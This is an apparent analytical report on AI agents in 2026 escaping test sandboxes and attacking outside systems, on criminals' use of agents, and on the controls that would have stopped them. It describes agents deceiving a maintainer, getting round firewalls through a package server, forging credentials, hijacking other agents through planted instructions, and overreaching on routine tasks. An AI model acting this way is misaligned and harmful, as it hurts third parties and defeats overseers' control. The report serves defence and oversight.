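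Demir did not realise that he was arguing with an AI agent, and its replies made him doubt his conclusion. He resolved the doubt by running the code in an isolated environment and checking it with Claude, which is from the same model family as the attacker. The maintainer then refused the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it notes in its technical report that the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment of a person who tested the code.

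The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's own security monitoring did not flag it until the morning of 28 July, when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The alarm came from general monitoring because nothing was tracking the agents' actions as they happened. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

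As at OpenAI, separate agents found ways to cooperate. One left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent picked up a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public. It also tried to expose a server containing attack code to the internet, but the setup didn't work.

A mistake in the tests explains part of this behaviour. Some agents on the harder range received the instructions for the easier one, which led them to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told them not to deceive people, because it had not thought such an instruction necessary for models with safety training. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with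 real people.

### Further cases involving OpenAI's agents

On 4 September, a group of researchers reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a little-known German site. The agents were doing a web research task and identified themselves as coming from OpenAI. They used the wiki to share answers and to discuss their environment and ways around its restrictions. Willison dates the first test edits to 11 May, the day before an agent left a note asking for a missing file on OpenAI's package server, so agents were discovering the same trick in two places at almost the same time.

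OpenAI confirmed the incident. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, a Reuters report, says that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks. The company had classed it as misalignment rather than a security breach, according to SiliconANGLE. This distinction has some merit, because a public wiki lets visitors edit its pages and the agents did not need to break in. Anthropic's agents did not need to break in either when they submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website, an incident Willison notes from a New York Times report.

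Fortune (2026) reported evidence that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 websites besides the German wiki. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested one news page tens of thousands of times, and in doing so wrote their queries about FBI crime data and one user's access key into a log that anyone could read. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found unauthorised edits and hundreds of thousands of queries to one of its data services. It also found failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, which are closer to hacking than anything that happened on the German wiki.

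Three of the researchers behind the wiki report also found that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems in May. RubyGems is the public registry of packages for the Ruby programming language, as PyPI is for Python. A successful attack could have become a supply-chain attack. OpenAI had not disclosed the attempt.

The intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, about three weeks before the one at Hugging Face, seems to have happened during training. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the company had since added monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

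OpenAI has since begun publishing cases more regularly. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes the six it released on 16 September, which included attempts to conceal mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission. Concealing a mistake is not hacking, so the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of break-ins. Four more cases followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI rated two of these as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

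### Comparing the incidents

The table lists the test incidents alongside the Hugging Face attack and the German wiki. Irregular built the environments for every incident in the table that involved an accidental connection.

| Operator and case | Route to the internet | Class of weakness | Harm | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Flaws in a package server | Exposed tokens, unsafe processing of uploads, broad permissions | Private code copied, credentials stolen, five customer datasets accessed | Hugging Face |
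| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Accidental connection | Basic website flaws | Several hundred database rows accessed, records deleted | Anthropic, in its July review |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Accidental connection | Trust in a public package, leaked credentials | Package run on 15 systems, one vendor's database entered | PyPI removed the package; Anthropic's review traced it |
| Anthropic, research model | Accidental connection | Exposed credentials, SQL injection | About 9,000 targets scanned, one company's systems entered | Anthropic, in its July review |
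| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Accidental connection | Password stored in a file | Administrator access, one person's data read | Anthropic, in August |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Accidental connection | Basic website flaw | Effects limited to the site's own data | Irregular |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Accidental connection | Flaw in a third-party service | Internal systems reportedly changed | Probably Irregular |
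| Google, Gemini | Accidental connection | Guessed password, exposed credentials | Three companies entered; no damage, according to Google | Probably Irregular |
| AISI, mainly Mythos 5 | Deliberate access | Trust in outside contributors | None found | A student and the maintainer, then AISI's monitoring |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Web access for a research task | Publicly editable pages | About 18,000 unwanted posts | OpenAI and outside researchers |

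Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about 0.004%, or one in 23,500. AISI's 10 out of 122 are about 8%, or one in 12. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, though its tests were not necessarily that much more dangerous.

Anthropic counted runs in which Claude gained access to somebody's real system, while AISI counted runs with any unsanctioned action, which could include opening an account on a public website. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's total would be close to zero, because its agents' main attacks failed.

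The runs also gave the agents different amounts of opportunity. All of AISI's agents had internet access, while Anthropic's total covers runs in which Claude *could* have obtained it, and far fewer may have had a working connection. AISI was also testing a single difficult challenge, with faulty instructions in some runs, while most agents in Irregular's scenario never left the simulation.

The overall rate also depends on which models were tested. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in the remaining 44 runs. The runs weren't independent either, because some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

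Anthropic's figure also covers only its first search. The January incident brings the number of runs to seven, but its transcript was not among the 141,006 in that search, so dividing seven by that total would be wrong.

Even the lower rate matters when developers run so many tests. Irregular puts its own rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and says that assessing a model before release takes at least thousands of them. At Anthropic's rate, 100,000 runs under similar conditions would produce about four break-ins.

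## What can today's agents do outside the laboratory?

Outside tests, agents can carry out most of the steps of a real break-in once a person has chosen the target and set up the system. Spies, criminals and activists used them this way throughout 2026, mostly getting in through exposed credentials, weak passwords and insecure settings. Outsiders have also taken control of other people's agents and used them against their owners. The recorded damage is serious for individual victims, but a good deal of damage has probably gone unrecorded.

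### The attack on Taiwan's government

The attack that came closest to running itself took place in early July 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. Someone used a group of agents to break into government systems in Taiwan. The Israeli security firm Dream later found an online archive of the attackers' working files and published its analysis on 12 August. According to the technology site Tom's Hardware (2026), the archive's 1,395 files showed that the attackers had built their system from Hermes and OpenClaw, two agent programs that anyone can download for free.

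SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes an attack that ran in 12 waves over about four days, with up to eight agents working at once on different targets or techniques. Starting from one government web portal, the agents worked out the layout of the national *single sign-on* system, which lets staff use one login for many services. They then guessed the passwords of 85 employaccounts, since the passwords followed a predictable pattern. Of these accounts, 84 also opened other internal systems, which accepted the shared login without further proof of identity. The agents found other ways in too, including debugging features that had been left on. They copied more than 2,500 personnel records and credentials for internal databases.

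The system chose what to try next by scoring its findings and plans. It scored each finding by the strength of the evidence, and each multi-step plan by how many steps it had confirmed and how likely something was to block the rest. Between waves, it searched security publications for techniques that suited the target's software. It also discarded seven findings as false alarms, including a supposed database flaw that turned out to be a mail server responding too slowly. Anthropic's models, by contrast, had kept building on early mistakes for hours during their tests.

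The agents seem to have run much of the four-day operation, but people did a lot of skilled work beforehand. SecureWorld's headline calls the attack "fully autonomous", but Dream called it "near-autonomous", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs described a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents. Diana Kelley, a security executive whom SecureWorld quotes, thinks that people picked the initial targets and goals. The operators also got past the models' refusals by presenting the work as an authorised security test. Dream said that building a system this effective "takes more work than 'just' running a model", because someone has to tune the agents and their coordination to the task.

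The ministry's statement confirms the attack and the use of agents, but the detailed figures come from the security company Dream's reading of the attackers' own files, which can overstate their success. Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, report that the government says the affected agencies had handled the attacks. Both accounts could be true if the agencies fixed the vulnerabilities after the records were taken. The ministry began issuing advisories on 20 July, roughly two weeks after the attack.

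### The hackerbot-claw campaign

In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw attacked several well-known software projects on GitHub. It described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" and said it ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

Many projects on GitHub run automatic checks whenever somebody proposes a change. Some had configured these checks to run a stranger's code with the project's own permissions, so proposing a change could be enough to take over part of the project. In *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory for the Open Source Security Foundation, Robinson (2026) attributed the break-ins to "common misconfigurations".

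Trivy, a widely used security scanner made by Aqua Security, suffered the most damage. In *Hackerbot-Claw*, an analysis for the firm Pillar Security, Cohen (2026) found that the attacker did all of it in under 45 minutes. It stole a token for Aqua's whole GitHub organisation, deleted past releases of the software, and made the project private. It also published a malicious add-on for a popular code editor under Aqua's name.

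Accounts of the campaign's size differ. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026), which draws on the security firm StepSecurity, reports that the bot ran code in five of seven projects and deleted 178 Trivy releases. Cohen counts six targets, three confirmed successes and 97 deleted releases.

Cohen had listed the attack on the software company Datadog as unconfirmed, but *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Datadog's Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports that the attacker did run a command in one of the company's automated checks. That brings the number of successful attacks to at least four. The attacker managed only to add a harmless change on a separate branch, because Datadog's other controls protected the main code and important secrets.

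The account's claim to be autonomous is only partly believable. Some of its actions were too fast for a person typing. In one case, it copied a project and submitted the first change to the copy 11 seconds later. But Cohen also found signs of a person at work. Somebody had started the account's own automated process by hand ten times, in four sessions at similar hours of the day. About half an hour after the theft of Trivy's token, the account began updating its public profile every five hours instead of every 30 minutes, which looks like an attempt to attract less attention.

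Cohen concludes that this was "a human operator using an LLM as an execution layer". According to the summary of the same analysis, the agent very probably operated autonomously. Both can be true if the person chose the targets and general methods while the model wrote and submitted the attack code.

### What developers have seen

AI developers can observe attacks that use their models, and their threat reports changed considerably within a year. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) found no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive abilities. Google also saw no breakthrough among the state-backed groups it tracked in late 2025.

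Anthropic reported a more worrying case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into trying to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic said the group used AI "to execute the cyberattacks themselves" as well as for advice (Fortune, 2025). CyberScoop notes that the campaign still needed significant human work.

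The security company Trend Micro, drawing partly on leaked conversations, found that one group used a similar approach to compromise six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. An AI agent supported the work at every stage, from breaking in to moving between systems inside the networks, and the group stole data in some of the intrusions.

Anthropic reported that by September 2026 the method had spread to every type of attacker it investigated. The table shows four cases from its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

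| Attackers | What people did | What agents did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian espionage group | Chose targets, adjusted the agents' workflows | Ran phishing campaigns, moved through networks, rebuilt malware when security products detected it | More than 20 organisations targeted; over 300,000 national identity records copied from a North African authority |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Set general goals, demanded ransoms | Searched for exposed credentials, explored networks, copied data | Data of about 200 organisations taken through one software provider |
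| Chinese-speaking group that included two university students | Built the workflows, took part in intrusions | Searched for unknown flaws and collected intelligence around the clock | About 50 organisations targeted; student data taken from an education company |
| French-speaking activist | Chose political targets, built tools | Scouted targets, reviewed code, collected records | About 140,000 records taken from a political campaign platform |

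People generally chose the targets and looked through what the agents brought back, but they often left the details in between to the agents. Anthropic describes criminals who told an agent to use a stolen credential or retrieve a certain kind of data without understanding the victim's network. In the most extreme case, attackers took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens covering over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and "AI agents performed nearly all of the work".

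The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google's researchers saw a criminal group use several cooperating agents to steal credentials on a large scale. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, expects criminals to favour attacks that are "faster than we can respond to".

These cases are not typical, as Anthropic says it selected "the most notable and novel threat activity we've identified to date". Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, summarises Anthropic's data on 832 accounts that the company had banned. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware, but only 6.5%, or roughly 54 accounts, had used it for lateral movement inside a network. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reports that attackers usually combine AI with older tools.

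Fully autonomous attacks sometimes fail where a person succeeds. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker whose agents could not get past login barriers. The attacker then broke into systems by conventional methods, stole data and ran commands. The evidence is thin because the OECD's analysis is AI-generated, but it matches the failed two-week attack on Perplexity.

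The attackers in the September report achieved all of these results with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are less capable than Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which may show that their safeguards work.

### Turning an agent against its user

Some attackers can hijack an agent the victim already uses instead of running their own. The risk is greatest when an agent reads text from strangers, has access to private data, and can send information out.

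Because a model can't reliably distinguish a stranger's instructions from its owner's, it may propose a step that the stranger planted. The harness then carries out that step with the owner's permissions, which makes the request look legitimate to other systems. A stranger could still fool an agent with no private data, but the agent would have much less to leak.

Anthropic's September report describes a successful attack of this kind. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would process. The system disclosed the credentials it held, including keys for several providers' AI services. The attacker used these keys to continue attacking that company and others. Within about four days, the attacker had tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies. The attacker was seeking access to an unreleased Claude model, but every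 attempt to reach one failed.

When a developer opened a project, the malicious Trivy add-on instead looked for five popular AI coding assistants and secretly started any it found, with their permission checks turned off. It then gave them long instructions that presented the theft of passwords and keys as a legal investigation. Aqua's add-on has since been removed from the marketplace. Cohen found none of the online repositories that its second version should have created with stolen data, so there may have been no victims.

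The add-on was already running on the developer's machine, so ordinary malware could have searched for the same passwords. Using AI assistants let the attacker write the instructions in plain English and leave the details to the assistants. Other criminals have adopted related methods. The Hacker News reports that in April a group known as TeamPCP began using malware that tampers with the workspaces of AI assistants, which its earlier malware did not do.

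Hackerbot-claw also tried to hijack agents directly, without success. One of its targets used Claude Code to review proposed changes. Hackerbot-claw replaced a file of project instructions that Claude Code normally follows, and Claude Code identified the trick within 82 seconds. Twelve minutes later, a second attempt with instructions that sounded more like an ordinary company policy also failed. At Datadog, Hackerbot-claw planted instructions in two bug reports that a Claude-based agent was sorting. The agent identified both as attacks and continued sorting.

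Four refusals are encouraging, but published test results show why they don't prove much. Hamsen and colleagues quote figures for three Anthropic models that have since been superseded:

| Model | Attempts allowed | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 40.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 58.4% |

The rates are not directly comparable, because Haiku faced only a tenth as many attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Opus would fall for about one in 400 attempts, Sonnet for one in 190 and Haiku for one in 12. Even a model as weak as Haiku would then refuse four attempts in a row about 70% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from what fails. But the calculation shows how a model can resist nearly every attack and still be unsafe when an attacker can easily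 keep trying.

### Overreach during ordinary tasks

An agent can also attack a system while doing a routine task for a user who never mentioned hacking. In *AI Agents Tried to Hack US and Canadian Government Sites*, Abdullahi (2026) connects the failed attempts that Transluce reported in September with automated searches for public data. An agent that can't find a table of government statistics through the normal pages may start testing the website for weaknesses, because it treats getting past the obstacle as part of the task.

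A few failed attempts can't show how often this happens to ordinary users. It would also be easy to miss, because a person who asks for figures and receives them has little reason to check how the agent got them, and the website's owner may see only a few odd requests among thousands.

### How capable the agents are

AI models' scores on tests of hacking skill were already rising steeply before the attacks of 2026. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI attributed part of its models' growing skill to their ability to work longer without help, which makes it practical to try many approaches.

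A capture-the-flag score is a limited guide to what an agent can do outside the test. The agent starts with the information that there is something to find and that the testers expect it to break in. A real network may have defenders who notice the attack, and it may have no way in. But a real attacker can choose among thousands of targets and abandon the difficult ones.

Documented attacks show how quickly agents can work after they find an opening. Anthropic describes one intrusion that went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, the attackers went from first access to large-scale data theft within hours. Because these attacks succeeded, they don't show how many other targets the same agents tried and failed to enter.

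Agents have also become useful for finding flaws that nobody else knows about. The Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's report had agents examine the software inside network and security products, write possible attacks, and test them on copies of those products in a laboratory. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some may turn out to be harmless or already known, but the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

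This kind of work suits agents because each attempt on the laboratory copy clearly succeeds or fails, and the agent can try again without a person watching. Agents are probably worse at judging what is worth attacking. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SecureWorld that an agent could map 21 systems but not identify which one "actually matters to the business". In most of the documented campaigns, people still chose the targets.

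### How much damage there has been

The number of publicly recorded software flaws keeps growing, but most never lead to an attack, so harm doesn't rise in proportion to the number of flaws discovered.

Even so, a small share of a larger total can mean more attacks. Suppose attackers exploit one in every hundred recorded flaws. If the yearly total rose from 50,000 to 100,000, the number exploited would rise from 500 to 1,000. Attackers may also exploit a flaw long after its discovery, so early counts of exploited flaws can be too low.

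Catalogues of software flaws miss many of the ways agents get into systems, so an agent could do a great deal of harm without exploiting any recorded flaw. The Taiwan attack relied largely on guessable passwords and settings that trusted logins too much. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen credentials, and one operator had collected them by searching 1.8 million Android apps. Robinson observed that attackers like hackerbot-claw increasingly go after weak settings "rather than software bugs themselves".

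Developers of capable models charge for access, watch for misuse, and close accounts, which may deter some attackers. An attacker whose account is closed can lose a carefully built system overnight. But criminals with stolen keys can use a model at the owner's expense, and their activity appears to come from the owner. According to Anthropic, the French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. There is now a market for such keys, supplied partly by fake discount services that steal their customers' credentials.

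Free software lowers the cost further. The Taiwan attackers built on free agent programs, and Anthropic notes that public hacking frameworks already provide much of the structure that the 2025 espionage group had to create. Google suspects that another group, linked to China, broke into other organisations' cloud systems to run an open-weight model there. A group that does this pays for neither the model nor the computers, and no AI developer can see what it is doing.

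Developers' reports will therefore miss some of the most careful attackers. Mishcon de Reya makes this point about Anthropic's data. The attacker in the OECD's account chose DeepSeek because other companies' safeguards had blocked him. Dream learned the details of the Taiwan attack only because the attackers' files were online. Ford said of the attack, "It's the first one we've heard about." Victims can also miss intrusions, as did two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered.

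Other errors exaggerate how much agents do on their own. Security companies have a reason to exaggerate, because they sell protection against the attacks they describe and a "first autonomous attack" attracts more attention than another stolen password. Attackers can exaggerate too. Cohen thinks that hackerbot-claw's claim to be an autonomous agent was partly a cover story for the person running it.

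## Would ordinary security controls have stopped them?

Ordinary controls would have stopped most of the 2026 test incidents. A sealed network would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents and AISI's, because the agents in those tests used an open internet connection. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but its agents got out through unknown flaws in the one service exempt from the block. Probably no single control would have stopped them, though several would have shortened the attack or limited what the agents reached.

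Few of these controls are specific to AI. Interim guidance from the UK's NCSC, summarised by Cunningham (2026) for the security company Darktrace, recommends giving AI agents distinct identities, limiting their permissions and access, and monitoring what they do. Careful organisations treat their staff in roughly the same way.

### Restricting outbound traffic

A firewall can block every connection leaving a network except those to approved destinations. An agent behind it may still try to attack a stranger's website, but the firewall will block its traffic.

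Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It says one measure that would have exposed the mistake sooner would have been to test every path to the internet before a run.

AISI left the internet open so that its agents could download tools. Limiting them to sites that supply tools would probably not have stopped the attack, because GitHub, where the agent submitted its malicious code, is a common source of tools. AISI would have needed a rule that allowed downloads from GitHub but blocked sign-ups and uploads. It already had fine-grained network controls in all its other tests. Willison found their absence here the most surprising part of the case, and the attacks that followed "entirely unsurprising".

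OpenAI's firewall blocked an agent's direct connection on 9 July, but the agent then got out through Artifactory, the package server, whose traffic the firewall had to allow. Firewalls also work only if the machines behind them can't change the network. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents with stolen credentials set up public entry points in its cloud systems, which may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to traffic from the internet.

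### Credentials and permissions

If every agent has its own credential, one agent can't read another's files and responders can see which agent did what. If the credential also expires after a few hours, a stolen copy soon stops working.

Separate credentials would have prevented the first message board used by OpenAI's agents, which relied on a shared credential, but the agents would probably have found a substitute. OpenAI removed the shared credential on 5 and 6 July. By 8 July the agents had a new board, which they built with requests that needed no login, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

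Expiry dates might have helped more at Hugging Face, where an agent found 14 user tokens in a public dataset. All of them still worked, but most would probably have expired by then if they had been short-lived. However, expiry doesn't stop an intruder who can forge new credentials, as agents were doing by 12 July with Hugging Face's own signing material.

In Anthropic's incidents, short-lived credentials would have changed little, because the models generally used credentials in the same session in which they found them. AISI's main attacker didn't need anyone else's credentials because it opened its own accounts.

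Least privilege limits the damage after a break-in. Hugging Face's workers had more permissions than they needed. According to OpenAI's report, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent got temporary credentials from a worker and tried to read wider lists of systems and secrets. Hugging Face's controls refused both requests because those credentials didn't cover them, which suggests that narrower permissions would have limited the damage.

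Least privilege would also have protected the security vendor that Mythos 5 entered. A scanner that routinely installs untrusted packages should hold no credentials for a live database. On GitHub, least privilege already limited what AISI's agent could do. A stranger can propose a change to a project, but only a maintainer can accept it, so the agent had to resort to persuading people.

### Segmentation and patching

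Segmentation would have slowed the agents at both companies in the OpenAI case. At Hugging Face, they used a stolen key to connect an outsider's container to the private staff network, and from there they reached the source code. A network that admitted only recognised devices would have blocked the container. At OpenAI, agents that had taken over one machine on 19 July could move from it into the company's cloud infrastructure.

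Anthropic and AISI had both separated their tests from their own internal systems, and neither reports that an agent got into those systems. But this kind of segmentation doesn't protect third parties, who were the victims in these incidents. Irregular points out that most security systems protect an organisation against attackers, and that few tools exist to protect third parties from an agent that the organisation itself is running.

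Patching promptly would have closed one route. The Linux flaw that OpenAI's agents used on 19 July was already public, and so was a method for exploiting it, which the agents adapted to their machine. Patching could not have closed the zero-days, because no patches for them existed yet. It also would not have fixed weak passwords or open connections, or stopped AISI's agent, which was trying to deceive a programmer rather than exploit a flaw.

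### Monitoring, and the authority to stop a test

Live monitoring means checking an agent's actions and network traffic during a run, so that someone can intervene before it ends. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim may somewhat overstate the system's effectiveness, since the company improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident.

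Anthropic tested its new monitors on its own incidents. The monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour, but a separate set that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

Monitoring a hacking test is unusually hard because the permitted behaviour looks like an attack. Irregular makes this point about its own logs, in which fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of steps. Suppose a monitor catches every break-in but also flags 1% of harmless runs. If one run in 10,000 involves a break-in, the monitor would raise about 100 false alarms for every break-in it catches.

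A much simpler alarm is possible when a test is supposed to be sealed off from the internet. It can go off at any connection to the public internet, whatever the agent intended, which leaves little room for error. This alarm would have caught all of Anthropic's incidents, but it would have been useless at AISI, where agents were allowed to go online.

Someone also has to be able and willing to act on the alarm. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after tracing a network scan to it. Stopping that one test would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible came from tests that started in July. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to keep all its cyber tests off until it understood the message board.

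Delay again made the damage worse on 19 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, the first alert came at 12:03. By 14:43 agents were reading the 956 stored secrets, and by 15:59 they had full control of an underlying machine. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of its alarm, but by then the agents had been active for three days.

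### Human review of code

Review works when a person must approve a change before it takes effect. Review by the student and the maintainer in the AISI case is the clearest example, across all the incidents, of a control stopping an attack. It would not have stopped most of the other unsanctioned actions in that case, such as the emails with malicious downloads, because nobody has to approve an email.

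At Hugging Face, review would have come too late, because submitting a draft change was enough to set off an automated process. In the Mythos 5 case, nobody reviewed the malicious package before it became available on PyPI.

### The controls compared

*Stated* means the operator has published the point about its own case. *Inferred* means the point is a conclusion from the published facts that the operator has not drawn itself.

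| Control | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted outbound traffic | In place; agents got round it through the package server (stated) | Would have prevented all four incidents (stated) | Would have prevented the attacks if it blocked uploads and sign-ups (inferred) |
| Separate, short-lived credentials | Would have delayed the agents (inferred) | Little effect (inferred) | No effect on the main attack (inferred) |
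| Least privilege | Would have confined the agents to a small part of Hugging Face (inferred) | Would have reduced the harm to at least one victim (inferred) | Kept the agent from accepting its own code (inferred) |
| Segmentation | Would have slowed the spread at both companies (inferred) | In place; protected Anthropic's own systems (stated) | In place; no agent tried to cross it (stated) |
| Prompt patching | Would have closed one route on 19 July (inferred) | No effect on the open connection (inferred) | No effect (inferred) |
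| Live monitoring | Would have raised an alarm over a day before the break-in (stated) | Would have caught the behaviour (stated) | Could have flagged or blocked it sooner (stated) |
| Authority to stop a test | A lasting halt after 27 June could have prevented the break-in (inferred) | No effect without an alarm (inferred) | Ended the runs within an hour of the alarm (stated) |
| Human review of code | Came too late to stop an automated process (inferred) | Nobody reviewed the package before release (inferred) | Stopped the malicious change (stated) |

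The operators' statements deserve some caution, because a company that blames a missing control is also implying that its tests will be safe once it adds the control.

### A zero-day in the boundary itself

Artifactory is the hard case because OpenAI had made it part of the barrier between the agents and the internet. After OpenAI blocked the first vulnerable routes through it, the agents found others.

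The usual answer is to add layers that do not share a weakness. Suppose each of a network's three barriers has a one in ten chance of containing a usable flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that an intruder can get through all three is one in 1,000. If all three barriers rely on the same server, one flaw in that server lets an intruder through all of them, and the chance rises to one in ten. OpenAI's firewall and package server were closer to the second case, because anyone who controlled the server could bypass the firewall.

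The calculation is too optimistic for agents like these, which search for flaws in every layer and share what they find, but it still shows why a second barrier helps. An outer firewall could have limited Artifactory to the public registries it needed. The first outside page that agents reached on 8 July was on a bug-tracking site, which a package server has no reason to visit. The firewall could have blocked that request and raised an alarm three days before the first break-in at Hugging Face. The firewall might also have had a zero-day, but the agents would then have had to exploit both flaws.

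The safest option is to have no such service. Engineers can copy approved packages into the sandbox beforehand and cut the connection, but this limits agents to software that someone anticipated they would need. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from the research environment.

Monitoring tools also need protection. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so an intruder who had got past the barrier might then have interfered with the monitoring. OpenAI now recommends extra controls against attacks on security systems.

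### The repairs and their cost

All three organisations no longer treat internet access as normal in such tests. The developers' plans date from the end of August, when some of the work was unfinished.

OpenAI is putting high-risk code inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network control, so that one compromised service should no longer open a path to the internet. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule could have stopped the agents on 19 July, two hours before they read the secrets, if the alert had counted as severe and responders had known which test to stop. OpenAI is building tools to find and stop tests quickly, and plans to end tests automatically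 when nobody answers an alert.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so the evidence for those fixes is mostly the company's own description.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic has added a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. A search of recent internal tests found that models had taken advantage of several sandbox mistakes, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

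Anthropic has also asked outside testers to follow new rules when they run its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The sandbox should connect only to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, since agents tend to look elsewhere when it isn't. The prompt should tell the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that there is none. This is sensible, since that claim was false in all four incidents.

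AISI announced that it would require staff to justify internet access case by case and was adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. AISI (2026) described "extensive work" on its test security by October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

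These fixes make tests less realistic. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. That is a fair objection for some scenarios, but it doesn't justify an unlimited connection, and in Anthropic's tests nobody had meant to provide any internet access.

Security controls also take time. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, which leaves little time for long attempts to break the sandbox first. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Competitors that skip such work can move faster, which puts developers that do it at a commercial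 disadvantage.

### OpenAI's test of its production safeguards

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while taking ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by as much as a hundredfold or more when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions that customers get instead of the simpler instructions used for research models. OpenAI's technical report attributes this result to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the harness for Codex, its programming agent, in another.

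If the result holds up, it is useful to testers, because clear limits take almost no effort to set and don't stop a model from attempting the assigned hack. The filters on public products are less useful here. OpenAI says these filters would have flagged the models' ExploitGym work as unsafe, so switching them on would have interfered with the test.

OpenAI wrote that the rate "can drop" by this much, which may describe the best configuration rather than the average. It didn't report the original rate or the number of runs. It also changed the harness and the instructions together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. And a test built around one benchmark can't show how the models would behave on other tasks, or with hundreds of other agents urging them on.

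A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when developers run tests on this scale. If 5% of 20,000 runs attacked outside systems, the production setup would cut the number of attacks from 1,000 to ten. In July, one agent found 14 tokens, which were enough to supply all the others. Even if the production setup makes agents less likely to attempt an attack, testers still need access controls to block the remaining attempts.

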